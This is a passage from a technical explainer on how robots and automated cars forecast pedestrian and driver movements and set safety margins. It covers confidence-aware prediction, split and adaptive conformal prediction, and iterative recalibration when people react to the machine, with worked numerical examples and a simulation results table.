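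A long run of predictable steps could make the robot so confident that it would react too slowly to a change. Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities slightly back towards equal after each step, which gives older observations less weight.

Researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. In one set of walks, people went around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about. The quadcopter that updated its confidence in its predictions almost always kept a safe distance, while versions with fixed high or low confidence came closer to people and took longer to reach their destination. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that updated its confidence was several seconds faster.

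The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the simulated quadcopter. The model also assumes that people don't react to the robot. But the update doesn't depend on why a forecast failed, so it would also lower the robot's confidence if someone stepped sideways to see what the robot would do.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the idea to Trajectron++, one of the networks that Day and Karamouzas tested around a TurtleBot. The network forecasts a bell curve of likely steering and acceleration. Nakamura and Bansal divide its variance by $\beta$, so lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.25 doubles the standard deviation. In their main example, a human driver makes an unexpected U-turn at an intersection. The automated car recognises the U-turn too late and crashes if confidence is fixed, but if confidence is updated,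 it detects the possible collision two seconds earlier and stops in time.

Early versions were too slow for a fast robot or a crowd. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, run the calculation in parallel on a graphics processor to update the forecasts 125 times per second. They demonstrated it on a real robot moving among several people. Their model tracks both $\beta$ and where each person may be going, but still has no term for the robot's effect on people.

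Lower confidence makes a forecast vaguer but doesn't correct it. With two options, the formula always gives the one the model rates more likely at least a 50% chance. If a model predicts that drivers will yield 80% of the time, but they yield to automated cars only 40% of the time, the forecast can fall only to 50%. In the earlier merging example, where pulling out is worthwhile only when the forecast is above 83%, the car would rightly wait. But if drivers learn that closing the gap makes the car back off, its caution rewards them for doing so, as it did on Cooper and colleagues' one-lane bridge.

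### Split conformal prediction

A developer can measure how large a model's errors are and set the safety margin to match. Conformal prediction does this without assuming anything about how the predictor works. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains the most common version, split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data.

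Take a model that forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The developer runs it on $K$ held-out cases and gives each a score, here the distance in metres between the forecast and the person's real position. The developer then chooses an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sorts the scores from smallest to largest, and uses the score at position

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the radius of a circle around each new forecast. (The brackets mean rounding up.) With 99 cases and a miss rate of 10%, $p$ is 90, so the radius is the 90th smallest error. The next pedestrian will be inside the circle with a probability of at least 90%.

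The 90% guarantee follows from ranking the new pedestrian's error among the 99 old ones. If all 100 cases come from the same source, the new error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee is the same for a poor predictor as for a good one, but the poor predictor needs a wider circle.

The argument holds only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probability of the whole set. Independent cases from a single distribution meet this condition. It generally fails when the held-out records show people dealing with each other and the new case is a person dealing with a machine.

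Suppose errors in the human-human records are spread evenly between 0 and 1 metre. With plenty of records, the radius that covers 90% of people is 0.9 metres. If errors around the machine are spread evenly between 0 and 1.5 metres, the same radius covers only $0.9/1.5 = 60\%$ of people. The system then misses four people in ten instead of one, and would need a radius of 1.35 metres to get back to 90%.

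Even when the cases are exchangeable, the 90% is an average over everyone the machine meets. If 80% of pedestrians ignore a robot and the circle covers 97.5% of them, it can cover just 60% of those who react and still reach 90% overall. Lindemann and colleagues explain that a guarantee for each situation is impossible without further assumptions, such as a limited number of possible situations. A developer who can tell the groups apart could calibrate for each one separately, but this again requires enough records of each.

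The coverage also depends on which cases happen to be in the calibration set. The true coverage of a particular radius varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for 99 cases and about one percentage point for 1,000.

### Adjusting the radius as errors come in

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the requirement that cases be exchangeable and changes the radius during use. A simple version, quantile tracking, updates the radius $q_t$ after each encounter:

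$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 if not, and $\eta$ sets the size of the steps. With $\eta = 0.1$ metres and $\alpha = 0.1$, each miss adds 9 centimetres to the radius and each success removes 1. The radius stops drifting when there are nine successes for every miss. (The earlier method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the target miss rate instead and looks up the matching radius. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, note that a series of misses can make its prediction regions infinitely large.)

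In the example above, the radius starts at 0.9 metres and needs to reach 1.35. On average, it gets halfway there in about ten encounters, when coverage is about 75%. After 30 encounters, coverage is about 86%. The method therefore adapts to the machine's effect on people without identifying its cause, but the first few dozen people meet a system whose margins are too small.

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, give a bound on the misses in any stretch of $W$ consecutive forecasts. If no error can exceed $B$, then

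$$\text{average miss rate} \le \alpha + \frac{B + \eta}{\eta W}$$

With $B = 1.5$ metres and the step size above, the second term is $16/W$. The miss rate therefore can't exceed 11.6% over 1,000 encounters or 26% over 100. Over 10 encounters the bound is above 100%, so there is no guarantee for a run that short or for a single encounter.

A long-run average also gives little information about when the misses happen. A system could achieve 90% coverage by drawing an enormous circle nine times out of ten and no circle the tenth time. A more realistic system might cover nearly everyone who walks past but miss most of the few who step in front. Wide margins in other encounters don't protect the people it misses.

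The update also depends on whether each forecast was right, which the system can't always observe. Zhao and colleagues correct for missing outcomes by dividing each step by the probability of seeing the outcome, so an outcome that the system sees one time in ten moves the radius ten times as far. This works only if the probability is above zero. It fails for a car that always waits when it expects a driver not to yield, because the car never sees whether the driver would have yielded.

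Zhao and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm that learned from a person how to wipe away a line. When the person switched from straight strokes to a zigzag, the robot's uncertainty rose and it requested help more often. This was a real change in human behaviour, but the experimenters had planned it, and the person was there to teach the robot.

A system can also change how it acts when the radius grows. Huang and colleagues had a simulated car switch from a fast driving policy to a cautious one when its estimate of possible error made a close approach seem too likely. They trained both policies at speeds up to 30 metres per second, then allowed speeds up to 40. The fast policy lasted an average of 19.4 seconds out of a possible 40 before crashing. With switching, the average rose to 37.8 seconds, but the car drove at 24 metres per second instead of 35. The shift was a conduct effect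 because it came from the car's own speed. Software controlled all the other cars.

### Widening the margin before changing the plan

Recalibrating on human-machine records runs into the same circular problem as retraining, because a new radius changes how the car drives and so how pedestrians respond. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, try to keep each new plan safe before anyone has met it. The procedure has five steps:

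1. Choose a radius $r_0$ wide enough to be safe, and compute the best plan that keeps the car that far from the pedestrian's predicted path, plus a minimum distance.
2. Drive the plan many times and record the paths that pedestrians take.
3. Find the largest forecast error in each recorded path, and calculate the radius $q_j$ that covers the required share of them.
4. Work out how far people's paths could move if the plan changed, and add that distance to $q_j$ to get the next radius, $r_{j+1}$.
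5. Compute the best plan for the new radius and go back to step 2.

Step 4 uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which other researchers developed to keep coverage when something may disturb the data by up to a known amount. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues treat the change of plan as the disturbance. They assume that moving from plan $\pi_j$ to plan $\pi_{j+1}$ shifts anyone's path by at most a constant $c$ times the difference between the plans, so the next radius has to satisfy

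$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + c\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert$$

The difficulty is that the new plan depends on the new radius. They get around this with a second assumption, that changing the radius by one metre changes the plan by at most a fixed amount $L$. Writing $\kappa = cL$, the condition becomes $r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|$. When the measured radius is no larger than the current one and $\kappa$ is below 1, the smallest solution is

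$$r_{j+1} = \frac{q_j + \kappa r_j}{1 + \kappa}$$

Suppose the car starts with a radius of 2 metres, the records show that 0.8 metres would have been enough, and $\kappa$ is 0.25. The next radius is $(0.8 + 0.5)/1.25 = 1.04$ metres. Reducing the radius by 0.96 metres could move people's paths by up to 0.24 metres, which is the margin the rule leaves above 0.8 metres. If the next round of records gives 0.9 metres, because people react more strongly to a closer car, the radius becomes 0.93 metres. When the records show that the current radius is too small, a similar formula increases it.

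The theorem's guarantee that the radius converges requires $\kappa$ to be below one third, a stricter condition than the one for safety in each round. As with repeated retraining, the guarantee holds only if people do not respond too strongly to each change.

Two case studies test the method entirely in simulation. In the first, a formula pushes a simulated pedestrian away from the car, and the predictor omits that push by design. Each round used 1,000 runs, with a coverage target of 90%. The radius settled at about 0.78, in the simulation's units of distance, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. When the researchers recalibrated without the extra room from step 4, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stabilised. A radius calibrated without any interaction was about 0.54, and its coverage also collapsed.

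In the second case study, a quadcopter flew among five others. Its safety radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five rounds, and it made better progress towards its goal. But every method compared was safe in all the test flights, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The study also used $\kappa = 0.6$, which is too large for the convergence theorem, so the theorem doesn't explain why the radius settled.

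The guarantee requires a lot of data if misses have to be rare. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want 95% confidence in each round's calibration, so they calibrate to a miss rate lower than the one they are aiming for:

$$\bar\alpha = \alpha - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With $n = 1{,}000$ runs and a target of 10%, the calibrated rate is about 6%. At that target, the formula gives a positive rate only with at least 150 runs per round. For a target of one miss in 1,000, the minimum is about 1.5 million runs per round.

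### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, tackle the same circular problem with a simpler procedure. They begin with no safety margin, record what happens, calibrate a radius, and move most of the way towards it. They repeat this until the radius stops changing much. If $\hat q$ is the newly calibrated radius and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1, the update is

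$$q_{\text{new}} = (1-g)\,q_{\text{old}} + g\,\hat q$$

This does not allow for how people might respond to the next plan, so the coverage guarantee applies only once the process has converged. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues aim to keep every round safe, but their method requires a safe starting radius and a bound on people's responses.

Binny and Dixit tested the method with simulated vehicles that predict and avoid one another. In the two-vehicle test, only one vehicle used a margin. In the three-vehicle test, all of them did. "Missed" is the share of positions outside the predicted region, and a successful run reaches the goal in time without a collision:

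| Method | Two vehicles: missed (target 15%) | Collisions | Success | Three vehicles: missed (target 10%) | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | – | 43.0% | 57.0% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated each round | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% |

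Calibrating only once made the margin too wide with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles the margin was too small, and the system missed four times as many positions as it should have. A developer who calibrates on old records therefore can't be sure that any error will make the margin too wide rather than too small.

Recalibration without retraining was less reliable with three vehicles. It slightly exceeded its target miss rate, and when Binny and Dixit ran it for more rounds, the margins started changing again. The first round also collects data with no margin, which is acceptable in a simulator but not among pedestrians, since 43% of runs without a margin ended in a collision in the two-vehicle test.

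### When people learn or act on what they believe

With these methods, once a developer calibrates on people who know they are dealing with the machine, the radius automatically includes the identity effect, as long as those people's beliefs stay the same. But if the starting radius comes from human-human records, it may cover 60% of people instead of 90%, and the developer can't find this out from the procedure until the first people have met the car. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a radius large enough for any plan the car might use, but on a crowded street that could leave the car with no way to move.

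The bound on people's responses is harder to justify. It requires that a small change in driving produce only a small change in anyone's path, but a pedestrian at a kerb either crosses or waits. If someone waits for a car at 30 km/h and crosses in front of the same car at 29, a change of 1 km/h has moved their path by several metres. The theoretical bound can also become uselessly large over long forecasts. A difference that grows by 10% at each time step is more than 100 times as large after 50 steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from data instead, which reduces the confidence of the guarantee and requires records of people responding to several driving plans.

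A third assumption, that people respond to a given plan in the same way from one round to the next, fails when people learn. Suppose the radius has settled at 0.9 metres and the company doesn't change the plan, so the rule adds no extra room. Regular pedestrians learn that the car always brakes and start stepping out earlier, and the forecast errors spread from 1 metre to 1.5. Coverage falls to 60%, even though the car drives as before. A news story about robotaxis that always stop could have the same effect in a day.

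The next recalibration would catch the change, but only after the car had encountered many people with too small a margin. A developer could run the same plan for two rounds, measure how much the required radius changes, and add that amount as an allowance for learning. Shorter rounds would catch changes sooner, but they contain fewer records. With 200 encounters per round instead of 1,000, the 10% target requires calibrating to a miss rate of about 1.4%, so the car has to leave room for nearly the largest recorded error.
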